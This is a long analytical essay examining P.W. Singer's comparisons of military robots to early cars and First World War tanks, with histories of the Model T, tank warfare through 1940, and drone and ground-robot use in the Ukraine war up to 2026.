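# P.W. Singer's comparison of military robots to early cars and First World War tanks

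## What Singer compared robots to, and why

P.W. Singer is an American political scientist who writes about changes in who fights wars and what they fight with. His first two books were about private military companies and child soldiers. His third, *Wired for War*, came out in 2009, when he directed a defence programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It is about the robots then used in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it became a best-seller. *Warfare Under Radar*, a Princeton Alumni Weekly profile of Singer, called it his breakout book. "Robot" here means any military machine with no person aboard, whether a soldier controls it remotely or it does some of the work by itself.

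In the book, and in articles, talks and interviews up to 2013, Singer repeatedly compared military robots to the first mass-market cars and to the new weapons of the First World War, especially the tank. He made both comparisons because he thought the robots of the time were crude early models of something that would change war.

### The robots of 2009

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, V Corps, the main US Army combat force, had only one drone (a robot aircraft) supporting it, and no unit used a robot vehicle in a tactical role. By the end of 2008, the American inventory held 5,331 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots, according to Singer's article *Wired for War?* (2009) in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. In his book, Singer gave the number of ground robots as 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 5,000 at the end of 2006.

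These totals can mislead because they count very different machines equally. A Raven, a four-pound scout that a soldier throws into the air, counts the same as a Predator, the 27-foot armed aircraft that crews in Nevada flew by satellite. The Air Force had only about 180 Predators in 2007. The best-known ground robot was the PackBot, a 42-pound tracked machine with a camera and a gripper, which bomb squads drove up to roadside bombs so that nobody had to walk there. The first generation of armed ground robots arrived only in 2008. The 2009 force was therefore used mostly for scouting and bomb disposal, and included a small number of aircraft that could kill.

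### The comparisons in order of date

Singer first compared robots to the weapons of the First World War, writing in *Joint Force Quarterly* in early 2009 that the war "may well turn out to be" the most apt parallel. Weapons that had recently been science fiction reached the front, and armies used more and more of them. The machines were "balky" and did not change the fundamentals of that war, but they worked well enough that no army could expect them to go away. Singer wrote that the United States was roughly where Britain had been near the end of the war, with growing numbers of an exciting weapon but no agreed doctrine for how to organise and fight with it. He added that the ground robots in Iraq slightly outnumbered the tanks Britain had at the war's end.

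The extract that the *Wilson Quarterly* ran that winter, Singer (2009), *Excerpt from the Book*, has the same passage almost word for word. In the extract, Singer combined the car and war comparisons. To show that a robot industry could grow quickly, he called the First World War parallel "again instructive" and then quoted a report from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on sales of Ford's Model T, which rose from 239 in 1908 to over a million ten years later.

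By February 2009 Singer was using the car comparison in its own right. In *Wired for War* (2009), a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York with the same title as his book, he said that the robots of the day were "the Model T Fords, the Wright flyers, compared to what's coming." He used the same line that month in a TED talk, *Military robots and the future of war* (2009), which has had about 1.8 million views and must be where many people came across the idea.

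That August, in a Brookings piece drawn from *Wired for War*, Singer (2009) quoted an unnamed robotics executive who also made the car comparison, telling a crowd at a demonstration to think of the prototypes in front of them as the Model T. In that piece, Singer himself compared the robots to the airplane. Armies first doubted the airplane, then used it to observe, and then frustrated observers began to carry grenades and homemade bombs aloft. He saw the same sequence in Iraq, where a soldier flying an unarmed Raven could not get his officer to see a man on the screen planting a bomb, and eventually flew the drone into the man's chest.

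In *War of the Machines*, published in *Scientific American* in July 2010, Singer again likened the PackBot and the Predator to the Model T and the Wright brothers' Flyer, without crediting the comparison to anyone else. He also repeated the First World War parallel, but called it "an apt" one, where he had earlier called it "the most apt".

In *The Future of War*, an interview that the Austrian defence ministry published in 2010, Singer said that some people compared robots to the computer, others to the car in "about 1908", and others to the atomic bomb. He himself said that the use of robots was growing as the use of gunpowder, machine guns, airplanes and tanks had grown, from small and often ineffective beginnings.

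Singer cited a different year two years later, in an April 2012 interview with the *International Review of the Red Cross*. In *Interview with Peter W. Singer*, Singer (2012) credited engineers with the view that robots were like "the horseless carriage in 1910". He did not mention First World War tanks there. So the Model T was a comparison he made himself, many times, while the years 1908 and 1910 came from people he had talked to. The difference between the two years hardly matters for his argument.

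### Why cars, and why 1914 to 1918

Part of Singer's reasoning is that "horseless carriage" and "unmanned system" both describe a machine by what is missing from it. At the Idea Festival in Louisville, he said of such machines that we can grasp only "what they are not, not what they are," according to Scientific American's *Idea Festival speaker*. People who think this way will build cars shaped like carriages and drones shaped like airplanes. In *Scientific American*, Singer argued that designers were just starting to move beyond such designs, citing a four-legged load carrier, a surveillance drone the size of a hummingbird, and an airship meant to stay up for more than a month.

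The other part of Singer's comparison concerns the stage when a machine works badly but people want it anyway. His best evidence was the demand for military robots. Soldiers who tried a prototype PackBot in Afghanistan would not give it back to the manufacturer, and commanders asked for some 300 hours of Predator video a day when the fleet could supply a little over 100.

An obvious objection is that cars, tanks and airplanes all succeeded, so comparing a new machine with them assumes much of what needs proving. One could as easily compare it with a failure. In the book's history chapter, for example, Singer recounted how the US Army planned to buy 780 Aquila drones for $560 million and by 1987 had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes. The robots of 2009 were also not literally a first generation. Germany sent uncrewed explosive motorboats against British ships in the First World War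 and built some 8,000 remote-controlled Goliath demolition vehicles in the Second, and an American drone flew 3,435 missions over Southeast Asia in the Vietnam years. Interest in such machines faded after each of these.

Singer could reply that the customers had changed. For decades engineers had pushed robots on armies that did not want them, but after 2001 the armies were asking for more than the firms could make. That reply is fair but limited, because it rests on a few years of war against roadside bombs, when defence budgets were rising steeply. Nobody in 2009 could know whether the demand would outlast the war.

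### A "revolutionary technology"

Singer thought robots were a revolutionary technology, a term he used more narrowly than most people do. He told the Red Cross interviewers that such a technology matters because it forces people to ask questions the previous generation never imagined. Some of the questions are about what is possible, now that a general can watch a battlefield from 7,000 miles away. Others are about what is proper, such as whether he should watch, how it affects the officers under him, and under what rules he may order a strike on what he sees. Singer's other examples were gunpowder, the steam engine and the atomic bomb. He scorned the idea that such inventions solve the problems of war, and quoted John Donne, who preached in 1621 that cannon would bring wars to quicker and less bloody ends.

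Singer also argued that a revolutionary technology does not give its first owner a lasting lead, because others copy it or adapt to it. His main example was the tank, which he said Britain invented and Germany later used better (the next section examines how well the history supports this). He liked to pair this example with a joke about computers. In *Prepare for the Robot Wars*, Singer (2009) told *Harper's Magazine*, "I doubt you still use your Wang computer," and noted that 43 other countries had military robot programmes.

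If the inventor has no lasting lead, the advantage has to come from something else, which Singer argued in *Joint Force Quarterly* was doctrine. The American military was paying little attention to it. When DARPA researchers asked officers what mattered for the future of robots in war, strategy and doctrine ranked third from the bottom. One sergeant's unit in Iraq received a Raven drone with no instruction in how or when to use it. The soldiers put a label on it in Arabic offering a reward for its return, and lost it within days.

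Singer saw two doctrines taking shape, and likened the choice between them to the arguments of the 1920s and 1930s over whether tanks should support the infantry or fight in a mass. Under the "mothership" idea, people aboard a ship or aircraft direct a scattered set of robots, so control stays in one place while the firepower spreads out. In a "swarm", each robot follows a few simple rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours and joining an attack unless enough others already have, and the group gathers on a target with nobody directing it. Because it has no centre, a swarm is hard to stop but also hard to command. Singer did not choose between the two. He noted that the best answer for tanks had turned out to be combined arms, in which mixed units of different forces cover one another's weaknesses, and guessed that robot doctrines might blend as well.

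### The computer and the atomic bomb

Singer also repeated a comparison by Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, who held that robotics was where the computer industry had been around 1980. Singer described the computer of that time as big, bulky and able to do only a few things. He concluded that people stop noticing machines that succeed. His own car had more than a hundred computers in it, but he did not call it a computer car. If robots follow the same course, people will stop noticing them too, and the serious consequences will be ones that nobody has thought of, just as nobody in 1980 was thinking about cyber warfare.

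Some of the scientists Singer interviewed worried about a parallel with the atomic bomb. Nuclear physics attracted the best minds in the 1940s because it was the most exciting field, and several of the people who built the bomb later helped found the arms control movement. On this view, people should argue about robots before building them, and perhaps some should never be built. Singer also compared robots to the bomb himself, mainly to show how important they were. He called them the most important weapons development since 1945, and possibly a bigger one than the bomb because they change who does the fighting. But he thought the comparison was limited as a guide to policy. He told the Carnegie Council audience that a state needs a huge industrial complex to make a nuclear weapon, while a hobbyist could build something close to a Raven drone for about $1,000.

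The choice of comparison therefore matters because it affects what people expect to follow. People who think of the car expect something like traffic laws, which did not exist before motor traffic, while those who think of the bomb expect treaties and regret.

### The 2013 essay

By 2013 Singer was drawing historical parallels for the United States as well as for its machines. *What Churchill Can Teach Us About the Coming Era of Lasers* (Singer, 2013), published in *Foreign Policy* that October, describes an informal poll. Over a year, he asked the American joint chiefs which period of history most resembled their own, and every one of them answered the early 1990s, when budgets and forces shrank after the Cold War. Most of them had been mid-career officers at the time, and Singer suspected that they chose the period because they knew it best.

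Singer himself chose the era around the First World War for his comparison. He likened the United States to Britain, an overstretched "status quo power" (a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *The Next World War Will Be Fought by Enhanced Humans*) that was short of money and faced weapons it could not yet picture. He saw Winston Churchill as the model to follow because Churchill had backed new technologies over the objections of his own commanders.

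Singer acknowledged two differences between that time and his own. Many more actors can now get the new weapons, and civilian technology leads military technology. The hobbyist's $1,000 drone was already an early sign of both in 2009. These differences fit his view that no first owner keeps its lead, but they also weaken the comparison, since governments built the tanks of 1916.

### Four claims

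Taken together, Singer's comparisons support four claims about what would happen next.

1. Robots will multiply, come in many more shapes and sizes, and take on more roles, as the airplane went from scouting to bombing to fighting other airplanes.
2. Doctrine will decide who gains from them, and the inventor may well not be the one who does.
3. The machines will do more on their own, and human control will thin out. Cars and tanks lend this claim the least help, since both kept their drivers, and Singer leaned here on the growth of computing power.
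4. Law will lag behind use, as it did with the car and the submarine.

Singer gave no dates of his own, though he cited other people's. Asked at the Carnegie Council how robot wars would play out, he said he was "really loath to go into long-term projections" because people do them so badly. In a 2004 survey he cited, officers on average expected humanoid robots in infantry combat by 2025, and scientists expected them by 2020. Robert Finkelstein, an engineer who helped run the survey, thought 2035 more likely for a robot as capable as a soldier.

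Singer came closest to giving his own timetable in the Carnegie talk, where he said that computing power doubles every two years, so robots would have a billion times more of it within 25 years. His arithmetic is wrong, because doubling every two years multiplies computing power by only about 5,800 in 25 years. A billionfold increase would take about 60 years.

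## What happened to cars after 1908 and tanks after 1916

Singer gave no dates for the changes he expected, but the histories of the car and the tank provide some for comparison. Cars spread very fast once they became cheap. Tanks did little to decide the First World War, and more than twenty years passed before an army used them to help defeat a major power in a few weeks.

### Cars

Americans had 198,400 registered motor vehicles in 1908, the year Ford began selling the Model T. By 1925 they had about a hundred times as many, an increase from roughly one for every 450 people to one for every six. The counts below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997).

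| Year | Registered motor vehicles | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 198,400 | – |
| 1913 | 1,258,060 | 45% |
| 1920 | 9,239,161 | 33% |
| 1925 | 20,068,543 | 17% |

The Model T cost $850 in 1908 and as little as $260 by the mid-1920s, according to *1924 Ford Model T Cars on Assembly Line*, a page from The Henry Ford museum in Michigan. Prices in general rose over those years, so the car's price fell even more in real terms.

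Much of the saving came from the moving assembly line, which Ford's engineers had working at their Highland Park plant by the end of 1913. The time workers took to put a car together fell from about twelve and a half hours to 93 minutes by early 1914. The Henry Ford museum describes a feedback loop in which a lower price brought more buyers and the extra demand led Ford to find further savings.

The boom began before the assembly line existed. Registrations grew fastest between 1908 and 1913, and by 1912 Ford was already advertising a model for $590. Ford's *TBT* (2021) also credits interchangeable parts. The assembly line then kept the price falling, so people who could not have paid $590 were able to buy cars.

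This history fits awkwardly with Singer's use of the Model T as an example of a crude first attempt. Casey (2015), in *Ford's Model T*, called the car "thoroughly modern" for 1908. Its engine block was a single casting, its steel was light and strong, and its transmission was easier to use than most. The last of the 15 million Model Ts, built in 1927, was not fundamentally different from the first. The crude cars came earlier, around 1900, when the United States had only 8,000 cars. The robot equivalent of a Model T would be a sound, standard design that became very cheap, and neither the PackBot nor the Predator fit that description.

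Cheap cars also needed fuel and roads. Fuel was already available because oil companies had spent decades selling kerosene for lamps. Melaina (2007) found in *Turn of the century refueling* that Standard Oil alone had 3,573 local depots in 1906. Horse-drawn wagons typically delivered within about 12 miles of each depot. Gasoline was an unwanted by-product. Refineries made about 7 million barrels of it in 1905, but cars burned only 600,000, and some refineries dumped the surplus in rivers. Early drivers bought gasoline in cans from general stores or by the pitcher from repair garages.

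Filling stations spread after cars did. As Melaina pointed out, exponential growth in cars began around 1910. There were about 15,000 filling stations in 1920, 46,904 in 1924 and 121,513 in 1929. Ford could sell to both farmers and townspeople because the oil industry, built to supply fuel for lamps, already reached them.

Roads lagged further behind. In 1904 only 7 percent of the country's public road mileage outside towns had been improved, usually with gravel, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). Ford gave the Model T high ground clearance and a flexible frame to cope with such roads. Model T buyers then pushed for better roads and were willing to pay a gasoline tax to get them. Congress began sharing the cost of roads with the states in 1916 and provided for a connected national system in 1921.

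According to Cain's *Mileage and cost of federal-aid highway systems*, the federal and state governments completed nearly 54,000 miles of highway under federal-aid programmes from 1917 to 1925. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chart VMT-421* shows that the miles Americans drove rose more than sixteenfold between 1908 and 1917, while the length of public road rose by only about a fifth.

The car's large effects therefore came from its price and from what people built around it. The United States, for example, had 4,000 trucks in 1908 and over 2.5 million in 1925, by which time they had paved roads and filling stations. An engineer could have learned very little about any of this from even a thorough inspection of a Model T in 1908.

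### Three tank battles

The British Army first used tanks on 15 September 1916 at Flers-Courcelette, during the Somme offensive. They were to go ahead of the infantry in twos and threes, break into the German defences and destroy the machine-gun posts. Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, chose not to wait until he had enough for a mass attack. Of the 49 tanks assigned to the battle, only 32 reached the start line and 18 went into action, according to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*. Nine reached their objectives, according to Campbell's *Combined Arms Tactics in the Great War Based on New Technologies* (2016), a Canadian staff-college thesis.

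The tanks also limited the artillery's fire. They were so slow that they had to start before the infantry, so the gunners left lanes for them in the creeping barrage, the shellfire that moved ahead of the troops. History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* explains that some lanes ran over the strong points the tanks were supposed to destroy, so those points were not shelled. If the tank then broke down, the infantry faced them without help from either tanks or artillery.

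The British took three villages and advanced just over 2,500 yards in places, according to Fandom's *Battle of Flers–Courcelette*, but did not break through. About 150,000 men fought there, and 30,000 became casualties, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The First Tank Battle*. There were 18 tanks in action, so they can have had only a small part in the gains or the losses.

At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British had 476 tanks, of which 378 were fighting tanks and most of the rest carried supplies. They attacked over firm ground without the usual long bombardment, so they surprised the Germans and advanced up to five miles in a day. By that night 179 tanks were out of action. German shells had hit 65, 71 had broken down, and 43 were stuck in trenches or soft ground. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and took most of the ground back. They could do so because they still had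 reserves. History Hit's *How Important Was the Tank for Allied Victory in World War One?* uses this to distinguish Cambrai from the lasting gains of 1918.

The attack at Amiens on 8 August 1918 went much better. The British sent in 414 fighting tanks, and the Allies advanced up to eight miles on the first day. They also had 1,390 field guns and howitzers and almost 700 heavy guns. The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens* describes how the gunners located the German batteries by sound, by muzzle flash and from the air, so they did not have to fire ranging shots that would have given the attack away. The tanks led the way, but The Tank Museum describes them as support for the infantry, which it calls the main attacking force.

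The number of British tanks fit to fight fell from 145 on 9 August to 85 on the 10th, 38 on the 11th and 6 on the 12th. The brigade report reproduced in *8 Battalion C Company 8 August 1918* shows how this happened in one battalion, which had 35 tanks in action on the first day. Twelve took direct hits, eight had mechanical trouble and one struck a mine. Only seven were fit for the next morning.

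### Did tanks change the First World War?

Singer's judgement that the new weapons did not change the fundamentals of the First World War holds up well for the tank. According to History Hit, the Allied armies needed few tanks to break the German front late in the war. The British force that led the final offensives had 59 divisions but only 15 tank battalions. Campbell adds that many historians see the failure of Germany's attacks in spring 1918, in which it suffered about a million casualties, as the decisive event.

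Other parts of Singer's parallel fit less well. He pictured Britain near the end of the war with more and more tanks and no doctrine for them, but the number of working tanks in the field was falling. Blaber (2015), in *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918*, called them "a diminishing resource" and found that the Tank Corps could no longer mount large attacks across a wide front after Amiens.

By then the British were also using combined arms, which Singer presented as the answer that armies eventually found for tanks. In July 1918 an Australian division and 60 tanks had won a small, carefully planned battle at Hamel, and General Rawlinson, who commanded the army that attacked at Amiens, specified that future operations should follow its example. But the British still lacked a tank that worked on the third day of a battle.

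The more dramatic story, that dull generals wasted a war-winning machine, comes in good part from J.F.C. Fuller, a senior Tank Corps staff officer, and Basil Liddell Hart, a former infantry captain who became a military writer. Fuller's Plan 1919 proposed sending fast tanks, which nobody had yet produced, deep behind the German front to paralyse its headquarters. Similar ideas were common among senior British officers by 1918. Campbell argues that Germany's early victories in the Second World War did much to raise the reputation of the Tank Corps and its champions in retrospect.

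Their complaints had some basis. William Robertson, the head of the army, cancelled an order for 1,000 tanks in 1916, and Haig later wanted to shrink the Tank Corps from 24,000 men to 16,000 to refill the infantry. But Lloyd George overruled the cancellation, and Robertson's successor ordered the corps to expand. The navy's demand for steel plate also held back production.

Singer's claim that the ground robots in Iraq slightly outnumbered Britain's tanks is harder to defend, and he gave neither figure. Britain built between 2,600 and 2,800 tanks during the war and had lost many of them by the Armistice. If most of the roughly 5,000 ground robots of late 2006 were in Iraq, they outnumbered the tanks by nearly two to one or more, so Singer was right that there were more robots but understated the margin. The comparison means little either way, because one British heavy tank weighed nearly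 30 tons, as much as well over a thousand PackBots.

### Twenty years of argument

After the war, armies disagreed about what tanks were for. One school wanted to spread them among the infantry, because tanks cannot hold ground and need soldiers nearby to deal with anti-tank guns. The other wanted to mass them, because tanks that stay with men on foot move at walking pace, and tanks spread thinly cannot break through anywhere.

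Britain tested the second idea early. In 1927 the army assembled an Experimental Mechanised Force on Salisbury Plain, in which tanks and armoured cars trained with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. It did well in exercises against ordinary infantry and cavalry, but the army disbanded it after the 1928 season. In 1931 the army tried an all-tank brigade. Britain eventually bought both slow, heavily armoured "infantry tanks" to accompany foot soldiers and fast "cruiser tanks" to fight on their own. O'Donnell (2025), in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization*, blames this split for Britain's fragmented tank development.

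Britain's loss of its lead in tanks owed more to money and policy than to the regimental system, a common explanation that Singer repeats. Until 1932 the government told the services to assume that no major war would come for ten years, and until early 1939 it did not plan to send a large army to the Continent. The regimental system probably did some harm too. British soldiers usually spent their careers in one regiment, and loyalty to the old infantry and cavalry regiments supposedly left little room for a new kind of force. The historian J.P. Harris, in *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995), also faulted some tank enthusiasts for wanting forces made up almost entirely of tanks and neglecting the infantry and guns that tanks needed beside them.

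The American case also counts against the regimental explanation. The US Army had much weaker regimental traditions, but its progress with tanks stalled too. Congress put tanks under the infantry in 1920 and kept the army short of money and men. According to O'Donnell, a historian for the army's combat vehicle programme, the army and its suppliers developed 51 variants of light tank and 38 of medium tank between 1923 and 1943. They started from a small French design, the Renault FT, and ended with the M4 Sherman, the standard American tank of the Second World War. O'Donnell treats this long run of prototypes as a model for today's robot programmes, since it led to a good tank. But it took twenty years, and some of the light tanks it produced were no match for German armour in North Africa.

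### Germany and France in 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks, while France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had about 4,200 between them. More than half of the German tanks were light models with thin armour and small guns, and several French types had better armour than anything the Germans had. Within ten days German tanks had reached the English Channel and cut off the best of the Allied armies, and France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began.

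O'Donnell writes that Germany began the war with "an overwhelming advantage" because it had designed its tanks to solve the problem of manoeuvre. This makes sense as a claim about how the crews worked, but not about numbers or armour. German designers favoured a three-man turret, which left the commander free to look around and give orders, and they fitted radios so that he could talk to the other tanks. In most French tanks the commander was alone in the turret and had to load and fire the gun himself, and many had no radio. Germany also put its tanks into ten panzer divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery and engineers, while France scattered many of its tanks among the infantry.

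People later called this "blitzkrieg", or lightning war. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argued in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995) that it was not a doctrine Germany had worked out in advance, though it is often described as one. Germany had been arming for a long war, and much of the campaign's speed came from commanders such as Heinz Guderian, who pushed on when their superiors wanted them to stop. After heavy bombing at Sedan, infantry and engineers crossed the River Meuse in boats before any tanks could follow. *The Digital Maginot Line* (Ferguson, 2019) likewise notes that the advance through the Ardennes forest surprised all of Europe, including Germany. French mistakes also helped the Germans, above all the decision to send the strongest mobile forces into Belgium, away from the main attack.

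Singer's lesson holds in a narrower form. Britain invented the tank, Germany used it better in 1940, and organisation and training mattered more than the number of machines. But Germany won with well-trained combined-arms units and a successful gamble, not a finished theory of tank warfare. It soon lost its lead because the Soviet Union and the United States built far more tanks and learned to use them in the same way.

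### A market and an army

Ford sold essentially one car design for 19 years, while the US Army went through 89 tank variants in 20. The difference comes from the buyers. Millions of people used the car every day and wanted much the same thing from it, so a maker who lowered the price found new customers at once. The few governments that bought tanks could not agree on what they wanted and had little chance to find out. Few large wars tested tanks between 1918 and 1939, and smaller ones, such as the Spanish Civil War, did not settle the disagreement.

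The two comparisons therefore lead to different predictions. If robots follow the car, their numbers should climb year after year as prices fall, and a slump should slow them, as the Depression did when American registrations dropped by about 2.6 million between 1930 and 1933. If robots follow the tank, the number an army owns in peacetime is a poor guide to what will happen, and the change comes suddenly, in a large war where one side is better organised than the other. The car took about 15 years to go from a good, cheap design to mass ownership, but there is no similar figure for the tank, because its timetable depended on when the next big war began.

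## Have robots changed war as cars and tanks did?

Singer's first two claims were that robots would multiply and take on more roles, and that doctrine would determine who gained from them. The evidence for both claims was patchy for about a dozen years after *Wired for War* came out. Most of the good evidence comes from Ukraine after 2022.

### The slow years

Before Singer wrote, Congress had set a goal in the defence authorisation act for 2001 that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed the second target completely. The army's main hope for ground robots was Future Combat Systems, a programme to build linked vehicles, some with crews and some without. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009, after the army had spent about $18 billion. In 2015 the army still had no uncrewed combat vehicles in its ordinary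 units, and the Pentagon was passing surplus bomb-disposal robots to American police departments. The demand for ground robots that Singer had relied on did not outlast the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Robots have changed war in the air. The United States kept flying Predators and their larger successor, the Reaper, mostly against enemies who had few weapons that could shoot them down. Other forces were catching up. Around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy many Armenian tanks and guns in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. But these were small or lopsided wars, and analysts disagreed about how much could be concluded from them.

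### Ukraine in numbers

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to a much larger test. According to an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), each side fields millions of short-range drones a year. Russia used 8,836 one-way attack drones in 24 hours in early December 2026, and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*). At the December rate, the entire American drone inventory of 2008 would have lasted less than 15 hours.

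Ukraine's unmanned units carried out 449,000 combat missions and hit 226,000 targets in July 2026, according to *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць* (Чиренко, 2026). All of these figures come from the Ukrainian side, which can log its own missions but can only estimate how many drones Russia launches along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres.

The casualty figures were compiled more carefully. Ukraine's defence ministry attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Crews record each strike on video in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, and Brave1, a state body that promotes military technology, verifies the strike.

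The drones' share is that count divided by an estimate of all Russian killed and wounded, which comes from a different office, the General Staff. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, calculated this share for September and got about 70 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the rest of the year, using the General Staff totals in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*.

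| Period in 2026 | Russian casualties attributed to drones | All Russian casualties | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August | 241,172 | 280,670 | 86% |
| September | 32,739 | 46,230 | 71% |
| October | about 34,500 (scaled up from 25 days) | 54,400 | 63% |

The share fell because the total rose by more than 40 percent while the drone count hardly changed. Either other weapons did much more of the killing that autumn, or the two offices count too differently for the exact percentage to be reliable. Units also have a reason to overreport, since verified hits earn points that they exchange for more drones and other equipment. The video check limits this but may not catch every case in which two crews film the same wounded man.

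Other official counts conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, noted that the General Staff's own tally was 3,213 since 2022, a lower number for a longer period. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave a still larger number, crediting drones with 95 percent of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. That figure can include strikes that hurt no one.

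It is therefore safe to say that drones cause most Russian casualties, but not that they cause 86 percent. How both armies now behave is probably better evidence than any of the percentages. Rushton describes a "kill zone" reaching 20 kilometres from the front, in which drones quickly find and hit anything large. Drones have driven tanks out of much of the fighting, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults.

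Weather still limits drones. Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November, and Ukraine's drone forces, a separate branch of its military, reported hitting 437 soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, 2026). They still reported hitting more than 20,000 over the whole month (Militarnyi, *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026*, 2026).

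### Ground robots as porters

Ground robots came into wide use later, but spread quickly. Ukraine's carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The defence ministry took the count from the same points system, in which units log each successful mission. Almost every brigade now has a company or battalion of them, because Russian drones have made the last stretch of road to the front too dangerous for trucks.

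Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry things. In one unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko (2026) in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and add little killing power.

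The evacuations show why commanders accept heavy losses of machines. A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometre trip. Losing six robots would usually count as a poor result, but it was far better than losing six rescue teams.

Robots have also attacked on their own, though rarely. The Khartiia brigade carried out Ukraine's first all-robot ground operation in late 2024. In November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported a much bigger attack near Lyman with 28 armed robots, an account relayed in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Eighteen supposedly carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were rolling bombs. The channels also said that Russian troops repelled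 the attack. Nobody has confirmed the attack or its outcome, and both the size of the force and its defeat suited the channels.

Singer's first claim has held up well, but the robots' shapes have been a surprise. He expected robots to stop looking like the machines they replaced. According to AEI's essay, the basic airframes have barely changed, and most short-range drones still resemble the quadcopters and six-rotor models sold in shops before 2022. The important changes were in electronics and software, as each side tried to keep its drones flying through the other's jamming.

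### The case that drones changed little

In 2022 Antonio Calcara and four colleagues published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* in the journal *International Security*. They tested three common beliefs about drones, that they favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and do away with close combat. In their theory, air war is a contest between hiding and finding. A drone has to avoid radar, missiles and jamming, which it can rarely do without help from other forces. In the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, they found that drones did well against old or badly run air defences and suffered against modern, well-run ones.

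For large drones, events have mostly supported them. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktars destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. In the spring of 2025, the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven American Reapers, worth about $30 million each, in under six weeks. But the argument applies poorly to drones that cost a few hundred dollars, because an army can lose most of them and still gain more than it loses. Even so, the contest between hiding and finding has continued, as armies jam drones, fly others that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, and use fog as cover.

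Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that the new weapons used in Ukraine were one more step in a long evolution. He found that tank losses in the war's first year and a half were comparable to those in the two world wars. Some attacks had broken through while others had failed with much the same equipment, and he attributed the difference to how well troops dispersed, used cover and combined their arms.

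Both works came before attack drones reached their present numbers, so neither describes war as it is in 2026. Biddle's tank figures come from a period when both armies still attacked with tanks. His underlying point, that a weapon can cause most of the casualties for years without deciding who wins, is harder to dismiss, since artillery caused more than half of the casualties in each world war. Drones may have taken artillery's role in a war that is otherwise familiar.

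New America's *One Year In* (2023), a brief from the Washington think tank where Singer is a senior fellow, took the opposite view. It mentions an article in "the leading academic journal in international security" that played down drones just as the invasion began, almost certainly the one by Calcara and his colleagues. The brief declared that the debate "is now over", which was premature, since Biddle's essay continued it six months later. Its evidence was that drones had helped stop Russian tank columns and guided Ukrainian artillery, and that armies were flying thousands of small ones. The conclusion looks much better supported now than it did then.

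### From 1918 to Spain

In a February 2026 interview with *New Eastern Europe*, Singer shifted his comparison from the First World War to the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, which he called "the closest parallel" to Ukraine. He argued that tanks, airplanes and radios had all existed in the First World War, but that armies in Spain combined them in a new way. He sees the same happening with drones, AI and networks. He said, without naming a source, that these new technologies caused roughly 80 percent of casualties, "maybe more". The Ukrainian figures for 2026 as a whole show a similar share, though they cover only Russian losses.

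The historical half of Singer's comparison is weak. Singer told the magazine that the combination used in Spain "became known as a Blitzkrieg", but both sides there had few tanks and often spread them among the infantry. The Soviet Union, which had supplied many of them, broke up its large tank corps in 1939, partly because of what its officers had seen in Spain. New America's brief makes the more cautious claim that Spain was a proving ground for what came later.

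Mitchell (2026), in *The Rain in Spain Falls Harder on Ukraine*, attacked the parallel more broadly. Most of the objections are political. Franco, for example, understood that he faced a revolution and secured the country behind him as he advanced, while Putin gambled on a quick collapse. The objection most relevant to robots is that countries watching the war in Spain tended to draw lessons that confirmed what they already believed. Six of the seven main powers of the Second World War followed the air war closely, and each drew different lessons. British and American airmen stayed committed to strategic bombing, partly because it justified their budgets. Mitchell worries that the US Army is now making a similar mistake with small drones.

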